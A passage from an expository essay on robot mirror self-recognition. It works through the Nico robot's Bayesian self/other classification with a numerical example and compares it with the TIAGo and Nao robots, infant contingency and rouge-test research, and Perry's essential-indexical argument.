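Things in motion tend to stay in motion, so a sequence in which movement continues is more plausible than one in which it keeps stopping and starting. The program represents this with one probability for starting to move from rest and another for stopping. Ten frames allow 1,024 sequences, but a standard shortcut called the forward algorithm computes the total over all of them by updating two numbers in each frame, one for "on" and one for "off".

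Gold and Scassellati reused the "self" formula, with the robot's own values, to model people because this let the program learn in real time. People's motor states are hidden, so fitting a separate model of them would have required the program to go back over its whole history repeatedly. Gold and Scassellati accepted that people don't move much like Nico, but argued that the start and stop rates hardly matter, because the program tells the two explanations apart by the match with Nico's own motors.

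Nico represents other people by adapting its model of itself, which only slightly resembles Gallup's theory that we understand other minds through our own. Its model of a person consists only of the assumption that something unseen turns the person's movement on and off, with no feelings, aims or point of view.

To turn likelihoods into probabilities, the program also needs priors, the probabilities it gives each explanation before seeing any movement. Gold and Scassellati set these to 0.8 for "inanimate" and 0.1 each for "self" and "animate other". The program multiplies each likelihood by its prior, then divides by the sum of the three products so that the results add up to 1. The priors mostly prevent hasty labels when an object first appears, and they matter less as frames accumulate.

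### Four minutes with an arm, then a mirror

Nico's designers initially set r, P(motion | motors on) and P(motion | motors off) all to 0.5, which amounts to assuming that a lamp is as likely to move as an arm and that running the motors makes no difference. They gave these starting values the weight of 30 observations, or roughly three seconds of data.

The robot then watched its arm for four minutes with no mirror present. It moved the arm to a random position about every five seconds, and each movement took about one second. The robot sometimes detected light fittings as objects, and students walked past in the hall.

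Learning which values fit the arm is awkward, because the program needs to know which region is the arm to learn the values, and needs the values to know which region is the arm. It gets round this by counting every region in proportion to its current probability of being "self":

P(motion | motors on) = weighted count of frames with motion and motors on ÷ weighted count of frames with motors on

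At first every region counts a little. The students move about equally often whether the motors are on or off, but the arm does not, so its movements make the two probabilities differ. The arm then fits the "self" explanation better than the students do, so it counts for more and widens the difference.

By the end of the four minutes, the values had consistently moved to about these:

| Quantity | Start | Learned |
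|---|---|---|
| P(random motion), or r | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| P(motion, given motors on) | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| P(motion, given motors off) | 0.5 | 0.11 |

Nico's view of its own arm scores 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62 on the contingency formula used earlier for infants. The score falls short of a perfect 1 because the arm often left the picture or the software lost track of its outline. Nico therefore relies on its arm matching better than the alternatives, not on the perfect match that Watson thought might mark out the self.

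Gold and Scassellati froze the learned values and put Nico in front of a mirror, where it kept moving at random. The probability of "self" for the reflection rose to nearly 1 during the first complete movement of the arm and stayed high. It dipped occasionally, probably because the motors take a moment to reach a speed the camera can detect.

Next, Gold sat in front of the robot for two minutes. He varied his movements from checking his watch to drinking water to juggling, without knowing how Nico was classifying him. The program quickly labelled him "animate other". Gold and Scassellati repeated the procedure 20 times, resetting everything to 0.5 each time, and the program classified both the reflection and Gold correctly in every trial.

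Twenty successes out of twenty are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and the only person Nico had to classify was one of its designers. But the starting values were so bad that the learning was clearly not a fluke. Nico had learned everything from its unreflected arm, so the result doesn't depend on it getting used to mirrors. Five-month-olds seem to notice when the direction of their own leg movements is reversed, but Nico's program never records direction, so a mirror that reverses it makes no difference.

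### Ten frames worked through

Suppose a region stays still for five frames, then shows motion in each of the next five except the third. At nine frames a second, this takes just over a second. The same ten frames can lead to opposite labels, depending on what Nico's motors were doing.

In one case, the motors are off for the first five frames and on for the last five, in step with the region. In the other, they are on for the first five and off for the last five. With the learned values, each frame contributes one of these factors:

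| Frames | Camera shows | Inanimate | Self, motors in step | Self, motors out of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | No motion | 0.98 each | 0.89 each | 0.27 each |
| 6, 7, 9 and 10 | Motion | 0.02 each | 0.73 each | 0.11 each |
| 8 | No motion | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| All ten multiplied | | 0.00000014 | 0.043 | 0.00000019 |

Calculating the "animate other" likelihood also requires the start and stop rates. Gold and Scassellati do not report the rates Nico learned, so the ones here are illustrative. A one-second sweep every five seconds means about 36 still frames followed by 9 moving ones. That suggests a per-frame chance of about 1/36 = 0.028 of starting to move and 1/9 = 0.11 of stopping.

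The program starts with a 50% chance that the hidden motors are on. They may have switched before the first frame, so the chance becomes 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.459. The probability of seeing no motion in that frame is 0.459 × 0.27 + 0.541 × 0.89, or about 0.605. Seeing no motion makes "on" less likely, and its chance falls to about 1% after five still frames. Later motion raises it to 93% by the tenth frame. Multiplying the probabilities for all ten frames gives a likelihood of 0.00072.

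That number is the same in both cases, because the "animate other" explanation takes no account of Nico's own motors. Weighting the likelihoods by the priors gives the following probabilities:

| Label | Motors in step | Motors out of step |
|---|---|---|
| Inanimate | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| Self | 0.983 | 0.0003 |
| Animate other | 0.017 | 0.998 |

When the region moves in step with the motors, "self" beats "animate other" by a factor of about 60. Both models use the same values, 0.73 and 0.11, but the times when the motors came on are known in the "self" model and have to be estimated in the "animate other" model. When the region moves out of step, the known times count heavily against "self", because the region kept still while the motors ran and moved after they stopped.

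A small lag lowers the probability of "self" less. If Nico's motors came on one frame before the region moved, the probability would still be 0.95, but with a lag of three frames it would fall to 0.62. Gold and Scassellati saw this kind of dip when the arm was slow to start moving.

The example also shows why the program needs the "animate other" category. Suppose Nico's motors stay off for all ten frames. The "self" likelihood is then 0.89^6 × 0.11^4, or about 0.00007. This is still hundreds of times higher than the "inanimate" likelihood, because Nico has learned that its arm sometimes seems to move when the motors are off. If "self" and "inanimate" were the only choices, the program would assign "self" a probability of 0.98 when a person moved in front of the motionless robot. Including "animate other" lowers that probability to 0.09.

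### What Nico lacks

Nico was not tested with a mark, and its designers acknowledged that it could not have responded to one, because it had no information about its own appearance and no way to match locations in the mirror to locations on its body. The program classified both the real arm and the reflected arm as "self", without registering that one was an image of the other. It did not classify the rest of the body, which had not moved and so went undetected.

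Gold and Scassellati thought Nico could learn its appearance by applying ordinary machine learning to the regions labelled "self". They also didn't see connecting the mirror with the body as much of an obstacle, since pigeons can learn to use a mirror to find blue dots on themselves. But those pigeons needed training, which can let an animal skip the other steps of the test. Their success is good evidence that reaching for a mark does not require self-recognition, but much weaker evidence that a robot with a "self" label is close to passing.

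Gold and Scassellati expected the hardest part to be the human understanding that a mirror image is an illusion or a representation. Nico has no equivalent. If its designers had programmed it to reach for whatever it labelled "self", nothing in its program would have made it choose its own arm over the reflection.

Robots have since got better at using mirrors. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) mentions a test in which a real humanoid has to use a mirror to grasp a toy hidden from direct view. But the paper is mainly about how a simple mirror can disrupt the general-purpose programs that now control many robots, so a robot that is good at handling objects evidently doesn't necessarily understand reflections.

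### Scoring the match in both directions

Nico's program kept no record of an object once it lost track of it, so it had to classify the object again. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, returned to the time window but attached a lasting score to each part of the robot. He used a robot arm with six coloured markers and gave the program only the markers' positions. This resembles the experiments in which infants saw their legs as a few points of light.

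The arm made 500 random movements in a session of about 45 minutes. Its markers began to move about 1.03 seconds after each command, a long delay that Stoytchev blamed on a slow controller. The program accepted any delay within 25% of the average, from 0.78 to 1.29 seconds. It then calculated two scores for each marker, based on Watson's work with infants:

necessity = movements at the right delay ÷ commands sent

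sufficiency = movements at the right delay ÷ all movements seen

The paper swaps its descriptions of the two terms at one point, so the fractions are a better guide than the names. A marker counted as "self" if both scores were above 0.75. Each score rules out a different kind of false match. A curtain that flaps every second or two will often move at the right delay by chance, but most of its movements will follow no command, so its sufficiency is low. A door that moves only when the arm bumps it may have high sufficiency, but its necessity is low because most commands don't move it.

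Stoytchev had to adjust the necessity score because the markers on the shoulder do not move when only the wrist does. The program scored each combination of joints separately, and a marker needed a high score for just one combination. Watson did not need this step because he assumed that infants kick with both legs at once.

To test the method, Stoytchev edited a second robot arm into the video. When the two moved independently, every marker on the first robot scored above 0.9 on both measures, and no marker on the second scored above 0.23. In another test, the second robot copied the first after two thirds of a second. This was the easiest case, because almost all the copied movements fell outside the time window.

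However, the program had learned its delay beforehand. When it had to learn the delay while the other robot was copying it, it averaged the two robots' delays and got 1.36 seconds, which was too long for its own arm and too short for the other robot's. Stoytchev didn't correct this because, he argued, nobody encounters such persistent copying in real life. That seems fair for a robot in a workshop, but the method relies on the robot learning its delay among things that move independently of it.

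The last test resembled Bahrick and Watson's experiment. A second camera filmed the arm, and a television within the robot's view showed the picture live. The program classified five of the six markers on the screen as "self". It missed the yellow one, which blended into the wall on screen. To classify the markers, the program had to ignore movements made while a marker was off the edge of the screen.

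Stoytchev calls this ability "self-detection" and reserves "self-recognition" for one that requires a much more detailed representation of the body. Both robots succeed by the timing of movements alone, so "self-detection" describes his results better than "mirror self-recognition" describes Nico's.

### Learning to predict the reflection

A robot can go further and predict where its hand should appear. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, put a humanoid called TIAGo in front of a mirror and had it wave its hand left and right, pausing at random. At first the robot could not predict where the reflected hand would be. A neural network then spent about ten seconds learning how the joint angles related to the hand's position in the image. When the robot waved again, the program added to its evidence for "self" whenever the hand appeared where the network predicted,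 and reduced that evidence when the prediction was wrong.

The researchers ran this ten times from each of ten positions, and the robot classified the reflection as itself every time. When it faced another robot of the same kind making the same movements at different times, it found nothing to learn and classified the other robot as not itself. It also rejected a person who tried to copy it, because small delays spoiled its predictions. Lanillos and colleagues add that the robot would accept another agent as itself if the two were perfectly synchronised.

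Unlike Nico, TIAGo takes account of space as well as time. It has to relearn the spatial relation for each mirror position, which is why it needs those ten seconds. It also started with a second network that the researchers had already trained to judge whether the motion in an image fitted the motion of the arm. *MirrorBench* (2026) objects that robot versions of the mirror test typically simplify the task or give the robot strong prior knowledge.

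Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that robots still cannot pass the original mirror test, and that their own robot did not learn to connect its reflection with touch in a way that would let it reach for a mark.

### Finding a body by random commands

All these methods assume that the designers know roughly what the robot's body is. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*. Their program is given a set of control signals and a list of objects, and must identify which objects the signals control. The "body" might be a robot arm, a group of drones or a set of lights.

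The program sends its signals in a random order, mixed with moments when it sends nothing. For each signal and each object, it then calculates

effect = average change in the object after the signal − average change after no signal

This is the same contingency formula, with the size of a change in place of the probability of a movement. To check whether an effect might be luck, the program repeatedly shuffles its record of when it sent the signal and when it sent nothing, recalculating the effect each time. If hardly any of the shuffled records produce an effect as large as the real one, the program counts the object as part of the body.

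Choosing the signals at random is better than only watching for a match because it prevents accidental matches, such as when a person and the robot both happen to move every five seconds. It does not rule out a person who watches the robot and responds quickly, because the robot's signal causes that response.

Sun and colleagues also ran what they call a mirror test, entirely in simulation. They placed a mirror in a virtual room, copied everything in front of it into a mirror world, and scored the program on whether it found both the original body and its reflections. With the strictest threshold, 99.9% of its classifications were correct when the body was a set of lights, 99.5% for drones, 98.4% for robotic dogs and 87.1% for the robot arm. The arm's figure overstates how well the program did, because about 29% of what it identified as body was something else.

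The scoring is odd for a mirror test. An animal passes by touching its own head, which requires it to treat the reflection and the body differently, whereas this program succeeds by putting both on the same list. By this standard, if a baby's kick switches on a lamp, the lamp is also part of the baby's body, but controlling a thing is different from having it as a body. Sun and colleagues do have a good method for finding out what a machine controls, which is useful when someone connects it to new hardware.

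*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a program that first separates the robot from others by matching joint readings with camera images. Nobody gives the program a description of the robot's limbs or tells it which figure in the image is the robot. It then uses the parts of the image it has labelled as the robot to learn a three-dimensional model of the space the body takes up. The robot can use this model to reach for targets and plan movements that avoid collisions. The program therefore has part of what Nico lacked, a way to use the "self" label to learn the body's shape and guide its movement.

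### A simulated infant under a mobile

The robots described so far look for a match to classify something. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a program can come to distinguish body from surroundings while learning to do something else.

The robot was a simulated humanoid with 23 joints, lying on its back, like an infant in a cot, beneath a revolving ring of coloured boxes. It moved its hands to random positions while a camera in its head filmed its arms, its body and the boxes. The program received the image, an estimate of the motion at each pixel, and the position and speed of every joint.

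The lower of the model's two layers learns from correlations between vision and the joint signals. It contains two pathways, which the researchers call "self" and "world". Each compresses its input into a short code and tries to rebuild the input from that code. The world pathway only has to rebuild the image. The self pathway has to rebuild the joint readings as well, and a picture of an arm helps with that while a picture of a coloured box does not. The self pathway therefore does best if it keeps the arms and drops the boxes. The layer combines the two results pixel by pixel:

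rebuilt image = mask × self image + (1 − mask) × world image

The mask assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the model treats pixels with high values as part of the robot's body. The simulator provided data on which pixels belonged to the robot, but the researchers used this data to score the model, not to train it.

After training, the layer separated the robot from the boxes well. It could still do so from the image alone, only slightly less accurately, so it had in effect learned what the robot's body looked like from the match between seen movement and joint signals. Gold and Scassellati had left this step for later. The separation was less clear for the torso, which hardly moved and partly ended up in the world pathway.

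When Manneschi and colleagues trained the model without joint signals, it failed to separate body from surroundings reliably. This control used the same kind of images, so it shows that the separation depended on more than arms looking and moving differently from a ring of boxes.

The separation also depended on the order of training. The researchers switched the world pathway off for the first 10,000 rounds. When they left it on from the start, it learned to rebuild almost the whole scene by itself, and the self image was nearly empty. They compare this delay to a newborn's poor sight beyond about 30 centimetres, which may help the infant concentrate on nearby things such as its own hands. The comparison is reasonable, but a newborn also sees faces at that distance, and the simulation had no faces.

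The upper layer uses the code from the self pathway and the robot's upcoming hand movements to predict how the code will change from moment to moment. The lower layer then turns the predicted code back into an image and a set of joint readings. Pixel accuracy was still close to 90% a hundred time steps ahead, but the predicted joint movements began to fall short after about twenty.

Training the lower layer first and then freezing it, which the researchers call scaffolding, took about 98% less calculation than training everything together on the final predictions, but was somewhat less accurate. Training both layers side by side, without passing the upper layer's errors down to the lower one, gave similar results to scaffolding in most respects. So the order in which the layers are trained seems to affect the amount of calculation more than what the model can learn in the end.

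Manneschi and colleagues call the resulting distinction "anoetic". They define an anoetic self as one experienced as distinct from the world but without insight or self-awareness, while a noetic self can be a subject of thought. They claim only an anoetic self, which is close to what other researchers call a minimal self. But that definition still includes experience. Their evidence is how accurately the model reconstructs pixels and joint readings, and that accuracy would be the same whether or not the robot experienced anything.

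The word "self" also rests on the researchers' assumption that joint signals already belong to the self because they come from inside the body. They describe the model as extending that self to part of what the camera sees. The description fits if we accept the assumption, but otherwise we can say only that the model has learned which pixels go with which joint readings.

The simulation contained no mirror and no other person or robot, and the researchers leave distinguishing self from other people for future work. A mirror would be easy to add. Reflected arms would help the model rebuild the joint readings just as real ones do, so a model trained in front of a mirror would probably assign both to the self pathway, much as Nico put its arm and its reflection in one category.

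## What the infant gap proves about such robots

The gap of about a year between matching movement and touching the mark suggests an argument against reading too much into a robot like Nico:

1. The robot classifies its reflection correctly by detecting contingency and nothing else.
2. Five-month-olds detect the same contingency.
3. They go on failing the rouge test for about another year.
4. So detecting contingency is not enough to pass the rouge test.
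5. So the robot's success does not show what passing the rouge test shows.

Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues argue in *Cultural differences in self-recognition* that, in children, noticing a mismatch between felt and seen movement can't be sufficient to pass the mirror test, because infants notice it from as early as three months. They consider touching the mark the crucial step because it shows that the child has explicitly connected the image with their own body.

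Getting from line 4 to line 5 takes an extra assumption, because line 4 is about a test that Nico never took. Line 5 is about evidence. A result is evidence of an ability only if it is more likely in those who have the ability than in those who don't:

strength of evidence = P(result, given the ability) ÷ P(result, given no such ability)

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. In the experiment by Asendorpf and colleagues, the ratio is about 1.02 for the 18-month-olds who tested an adult who was copying them, so noticing that looser kind of contingency was almost no evidence of self-recognition.

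We can work out the ratio for Nico from its program. The program's calculation doesn't refer to a self-concept, so adding one without changing the calculation would leave the labels as accurate as before. The ratio is therefore 1, and line 5 holds for a self-concept regardless of what infants do.

Infants seem able to match movement they see to their own without recognizing themselves. This counts against the argument that Nico has full self-recognition because self-recognition is simply matching movement. The infant evidence also matters for robots that rely on large trained networks, because nobody can tell from inspecting such a network what its success depends on.

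### Whether Nico detects what infants detect

Nico's program records only whether a region is moving, while five-month-old infants are also sensitive to the direction of movement. If Nico were put in Rochat and Morgan's experiment, with left and right swapped on one screen, both views would start and stop with its motors, so the program would label both "self". It would also give that label to a person's arm that went down whenever Nico's arm went up, as long as the timing matched.

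This limit comes more from the version Gold and Scassellati built than from their method. They note that the same formulas would work if the program recorded a complete set of joint readings and a path through space, but they chose yes-or-no values for simplicity. TIAGo comes closer to the infants because the network that Lanillos and colleagues trained in advance sorted the motion in the image into ten directions. If they had shown TIAGo its own hand with left and right swapped, that network would probably have classified the movement as not caused by the robot.

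Nico's perfect record doesn't necessarily mean it detects contingency better than infants do, because the two were measured differently. Gold and Scassellati could read Nico's probabilities directly from the program, while Bahrick and Watson had to infer what infants noticed from where they looked. Nine of their 60 five-month-olds didn't look mostly at the noncontingent screen, but some of those nine may still have noticed the match.

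The argument against Nico holds even though infants and Nico detect different things. If infants who register both timing and direction still fail the rouge test, registering timing alone is even less likely to be enough. A robot that matched movement far more finely than any infant would be a harder case, because the infants' failure doesn't show that a much better match would also be insufficient. But even a perfect match would only help the robot establish whose image it is, not how the face looks without a mark.

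### What the infants' failure shows

Line 4 is ambiguous. If infants fail the rouge test only because they can't get a hand to their cheek, then detecting contingency is insufficient only because the test also requires a motor skill. A defender of Nico could then say that five-month-olds recognise themselves but can't reach the mark, and that Nico is in the same position. To answer this, we need evidence that infants who fail lack something other than reaching skill or motivation.

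The evidence on reaching is fairly good for infants near their first birthday. *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face* followed 24 infants until each had reached all eight places on the face and head in a single visit, though three missed some visits. The study covered ages up to 11 months, so most of the others presumably managed this before they were one. In about a fifth of successful contacts, the infants first touched the target with something other than a hand, and the targets vibrated, unlike rouge. But most infants seem physically able to reach the relevant places at least six months before they typically pass the mirror test.

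Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006), in *Mirror Self-Recognition beyond the Face*, provide a more direct comparison. In the first of three experiments, they put stickers on the legs and faces of toddlers aged 18 and 24 months, where the stickers could be seen only in a mirror. The toddlers touched the stickers on their legs about as often as those on their faces. If the main obstacle were finding a place on a face they can't see, they should have done better with their legs, which they have been looking at and grabbing for most of their lives. The result doesn't rule out a lack of interest in stickers, which would lower both rates, and it doesn't show what happens at 12 months.

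Motivation is harder to rule out. The doll experiment suggests that it accounts for only about a month of the gap, but a child might still be indifferent to the mark after cleaning a doll. The memory experiment by Grosse Wiesmann, Southgate and colleagues is more useful because it involved no mark. *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (2025) reports that 18-month-olds who didn't recognise themselves remembered only the objects assigned to a puppet. These infants were no younger than those who did recognise themselves, and no worse at holding back an impulse.

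However, the evidence that recognisers remembered their own objects better was weak at 18 months. The researchers found this effect again in a separate group of slightly older toddlers, but relied on parents to say whether those toddlers recognised themselves in mirrors. So the experiment gives better evidence that non-recognisers favour other people's objects than that children begin to favour their own as soon as they pass the mirror test.

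Many children between about 12 and 18 months therefore seem to lack something other than reach or motivation. The part of the gap that supports the argument is closer to six months than to a year, but the argument doesn't depend on its length.

The argument also doesn't depend much on which ability is missing. It could be the thought "that's me", a self-concept, or the capacity to compare two models of the same thing, and Nico has none of these. The argument would fail against Nico only if the older infants lacked nothing but reaching skill and motivation.

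### From the robot back to the child

Gold and Scassellati reasoned in the opposite direction, from the robot to living things. They contrasted theories in which mirror self-recognition requires social understanding, such as some idea of how one appears to others, with Mitchell's theory that it comes from matching the movement one feels to the movement one sees. Nico succeeded without social understanding, so they concluded that it isn't necessarily a prerequisite. This is part of their argument that the mirror test may not be about self-awareness.

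Nico shows that a system can pick out its own reflection without understanding other people. But a mechanism can be sufficient for the task without being the one children use. Similarly, a ticket machine can give the right change without understanding money, but that isn't evidence about whether a ticket clerk understands it.

Nico's mechanism was also only enough for classification, so its success can't show that a child could use it to notice and touch the mark.

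Nico also isn't a close model of Mitchell's theory, though Gold and Scassellati took it to support that theory. Hoffmann and colleagues read Mitchell's matching as probably mainly a spatial comparison of postures, and Nico's program doesn't represent postures, either felt or seen. Nico supports the general idea that matching can accomplish a lot, but it doesn't demonstrate the kind of matching Mitchell describes.

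James Anderson and Gordon Gallup object to this kind of robot research altogether. In a passage Lanillos and colleagues quote, they argue that simulating some features of self-recognition doesn't mean that the mechanisms are "the same, similar, or even remotely related". Their argument is right, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms are different either. Lanillos and colleagues largely accept the objection. They agree that the simplified experiments leave it debatable whether robots recognise themselves the way chimpanzees do, and they limit their claims to how a robot's movements and senses fit together.

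Comparing mistakes is a better way to tell whether two systems work alike. The unfamiliar trousers that Nielsen and colleagues used to disguise toddlers' legs would have made no difference to Nico's program, since it keeps no record of what anything looks like. So by the age children pass the mirror test, they are using information that Nico doesn't have. Something like Nico's timing match could still be part of what they do.

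### Four minutes against nearly two years

Gold and Scassellati recognised that if such a simple calculation is enough, they still had to explain why humans take nearly two years to recognise themselves, and why adult chimpanzees need a few days with a mirror before they stop treating the reflection as another animal.

They suggested that people and chimpanzees use more complicated models of how their movements look, which take longer to learn. A detailed model would also produce expectations about where a moving hand should appear, which a mirror would violate. Some species might fail the test because they grow up too quickly to learn a model that is detailed enough to produce these expectations but flexible enough to cope with a mirror.

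The infant evidence counts against this explanation of the human delay. Five-month-olds already match movement in time and direction, so learning a complicated model might account for the first few months, but not for the year that follows. The mirror's geometry also seems an unlikely cause. An ordinary mirror leaves left on the left and up at the top, and reverses only depth, so a hand moving forward seems to come towards you. Infants can recognise the match from an unfamiliar angle, and most of those in Western studies see a mirror every day. It would be surprising if they needed a year to adjust to this one reversal when chimpanzees seem to do so within days.

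A simpler answer is that the two times measure different things. In its four minutes, Nico made roughly 48 arm movements and collected about 2,160 frames, which it used to estimate three probabilities and how often its motors start and stop. Its designers had already supplied the vision software and the three possible labels. An infant has to develop whatever does these jobs in a human brain while also learning to control a growing body.

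The end points also differ, since Nico's is a label and the child's is a touch. Five months is only an upper limit on the comparable human age, because nobody knows how much experience an infant needs to learn the match. We therefore don't know whether children take much longer than Nico to do what it did, so we don't yet need to explain why they would.

### A robot that touches the mark

Hoffmann and colleagues built a system that produces the behaviour Nico lacked. When they put Nao, a small humanoid robot, in front of a mirror with a coloured note stuck on its face, it reached for the note.

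The robot first learned what its face looks like. It collected 800 pictures of its reflection as it turned its head slightly in front of the mirror. From these pictures, a neural network learned to use the angles of the head to predict how the unmarked face should look for any small turn.

The program then compared the predicted face with the one in the mirror. A large difference doesn't always mean a mark, because the network is bad at predicting some parts of the face, such as the eyes. The program therefore scored each pixel by how unusual its error was:

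novelty = (error now − average error) ÷ variance of the error

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a cheek pixel and an eye pixel both have an error of 0.3. If the cheek's error is usually about 0.02, with a variance of 0.0004, its novelty is (0.3 − 0.02) ÷ 0.0004 = 700. If the eye's error is usually about 0.1, with a variance of 0.01, its novelty is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.01 = 20. When the researchers left out the variance, many ordinary parts of the face stood out and the program could no longer separate the mark properly.

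Finally, the program picked the most novel region, and a second network converted its position in the image into angles for two head joints and three arm joints. To train this network, the researchers put marks in different places, manually moved the robot's arm and head until its hand was close to each mark, and recorded the joint angles. Afterwards, the robot reached for notes of different colours and sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues assessed the reaching by looking at examples and did not measure a success rate. The system also worked on a second Nao with a very different face, but they had to repeat the training.

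The robot never worked out that the face in the mirror was its own. Hoffmann and colleagues say they assumed it could identify itself. They had in mind earlier robots, such as TIAGo, as examples of how it might do so, but their program included no such check. The robot would probably have reached in the same way if it had seen another Nao of the same model with a note on its forehead.

The program had some of the information it needed to check whether the face was the robot's own. It predicted the face from the angles of the robot's head, so a face that turned differently would have matched the prediction less well. But the program used mismatches only to look for a mark.

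The robot also mapped the mark's position in the image directly to a set of joint angles, without working out where the mark was on its body. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that marks off the face, outside the trained region, could lead to unwanted movements. They describe the reaching as "greatly simplified and engineered" and acknowledge that the robot passes by skipping some of the steps.

The robot had learned to reproduce movements that people had put its arm through, in response to a signal that people had chosen. Later descriptions can overstate this result. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) write that "a reaching behaviour emerges" when the robot sees something new on its face, and add that the robot had learned how to reach for its face.

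Nao is nevertheless a better example for Gold and Scassellati's argument than Nico was. It touches the mark without self-awareness, social understanding or contingency detection, so a touch alone can't prove that whatever made it has recognised itself. A child's touch can still be evidence, because nobody moves a toddler's arm to their nose again and again before the rouge test. The strength of the evidence depends on how the child or robot came to touch the mark.

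### Why an infant age doesn't fit a robot

Saying that Nico is at the five-month level doesn't tell us what else it can do or what it will do next. Nico won't start touching marks after running for another year, for example. Ages are useful for describing children because many of their abilities develop together, in roughly the same order. If a doctor says that a two-year-old talks like an 18-month-old, parents learn something about what the child can probably do now and what is likely to come next.

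Even Nico's own features suggest different ages. Its designers gave it the proportions of a one-year-old. It can't register the direction of a movement, which infants can do by five months, but it labels its reflection "self", which nobody has shown a five-month-old doing. Nao is a stranger case because it does what children do at 18 months but can't do the matching they do at five months.

The human order therefore doesn't bind machines in either direction. A robot that detects contingency needn't be on the way to touching the mark, and a robot that touches the mark needn't have detected any contingency. A list of separate abilities describes these robots better than an age:

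| Ability | Five-month-old | 18-month-old who passes | Nico | TIAGo | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the timing of movement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not used |
| Matches its direction | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Not used |
| Works out that the image is its own | Unknown | Probably | Assigns the label "self" | Assigns the label "self" | Assumed by the designers |
| Knows how its face usually looks | Finds it familiar | Probably | No | No | Yes |
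| Touches a mark on its face | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, where trained |
| Favours its own objects in memory | Not known | Some evidence | No | No | No |

A single age can mislead even for children. Ross and colleagues gave infants of 15 to 18 months in Scotland, Turkey and Zambia both the mirror test and a task in which their own body was in the way. In Moore and colleagues' 2007 version of the second task, a child stands on a mat attached to a toy shopping trolley and is encouraged to push the trolley to their mother. It won't move until the child realises that they are standing on the mat and steps off. In that study, 21-month-olds did better than 15-month-olds, but age made no difference when a heavy object, rather than the child, held the mat down. The older children had apparently learned something about their own bodies, not just about weights.

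The Scottish infants did best on the mirror test, and the Zambian infants did best on the task in which their own body was the obstacle. Turkish infants did about as well as the Zambians on the obstacle task and better than them on the mirror test. Ross and colleagues suggest that the mirror test suits children whose parents encourage independence, while the obstacle task suits those whose parents emphasise their relations with others. The infants might also have differed in how readily they followed an adult's request, since only the obstacle task includes one. Either way, children of the same age had different strengths on two tests meant to measure awareness of oneself as an object, so it makes no sense to ask which group was more self-aware overall.

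A list of abilities has its own weakness, since designers can add items one at a time. A robot running both TIAGo's program and Nao's program would classify its reflection and touch a mark. But if the two programs ran separately, the robot would still reach for a note on another robot's forehead while correctly labelling that robot as not itself. Butz and colleagues argue that a single model that could handle many different experiments would be a stronger model of a human-like minimal self. In the mirror task, the first test of such a model is whether the robot reaches for the mark because it has worked out that the face is its own.

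## Lean and rich readings of a robot's success

People who say that a robot "recognises itself" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would have to be true of the machine |
|---|---|
| It tracks a correlation | Its label depends on how well its motor readings match the motion its camera picks up |
| It has a functional minimal self | It keeps track of which body is its own and which events it caused, and uses this to guide what it does |
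| It represents the image as itself | It treats what it learns about the thing in the image as information about the body it controls, and it can be wrong about this |
| It is conscious of itself | There is something it is like to be the machine, and it experiences its body or actions as its own |

The lean reading is only that Nico tracks a correlation, which nobody disputes. Richer readings make further claims, but evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for another, because an animal might feel things without ever identifying itself with anything it sees, and a machine might track its own body very well without feeling anything.

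### The shopper with the torn sack

A robot can represent something that is in fact itself without representing it as itself. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) gives the classic example. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each trip round the counter, and he finally realised that the sack was in his own cart.

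Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He was that shopper, so his belief was true of himself, but it only led him to keep pushing his cart. He stopped and looked in his cart when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No description can replace the "I" in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

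Perry adds a version with mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a man with a torn sack, doesn't realise that the man is his own reflection, and says, "he is making a mess". His belief about the person he sees is true, and that person is himself, but he speeds up to catch the man.

Perry's solution is to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, although each believes something about a different person. Perry sorts these states by their role in action.

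Some philosophers think there is nothing special to explain about first-person thought. According to *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) sets out to show that the whole topic is an illusion, and Perry's answer to it is devastating. Robots give the sceptics some support. Nico's commands reach only Nico's motors, so it can move its own arm without representing whose arm it is. Acting on one's own body therefore doesn't require a thought about oneself. But Perry's case is about what changes when someone connects a thing they have been watching from outside with the body they are already moving.

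*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) calls feeling hungry "self-informative", because it tells me about me, and eating "self-effecting". If a robot represents its reflection as itself, it should combine facts about the reflection with the facts it gets from its own joints, and those facts should affect what it does with its own arm. When Nico labels its reflection "self", nothing of this kind happens, and it goes on waving much as Perry went on pushing his cart.

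### A twin and an imitator

Suppose engineers place a second Nico in view of the first and send both robots' arms the same commands. The second robot's arm starts and stops with the first robot's motors, so the first robot's program has to label it "self". In the earlier ten-frame example, the second robot's arm would get the same probability as the reflection, 0.983.

If the twin is also running the program, it will label the same two arms "self". Two shoppers who both think "I am making a mess" are in the same state, but each is thinking about a different person. The twins' labels don't refer to different robots in this way, because each program applies its label to both arms. What the label refers to is therefore better described as "moves when these commands run" than as "me".

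Nico's commands move the twin's arm, so it is defensible to call the arm part of Nico's body when talking about control. But Nico gets no readings from the twin's joints, so if someone grabbed the twin's arm, Nico's motor readings wouldn't change.

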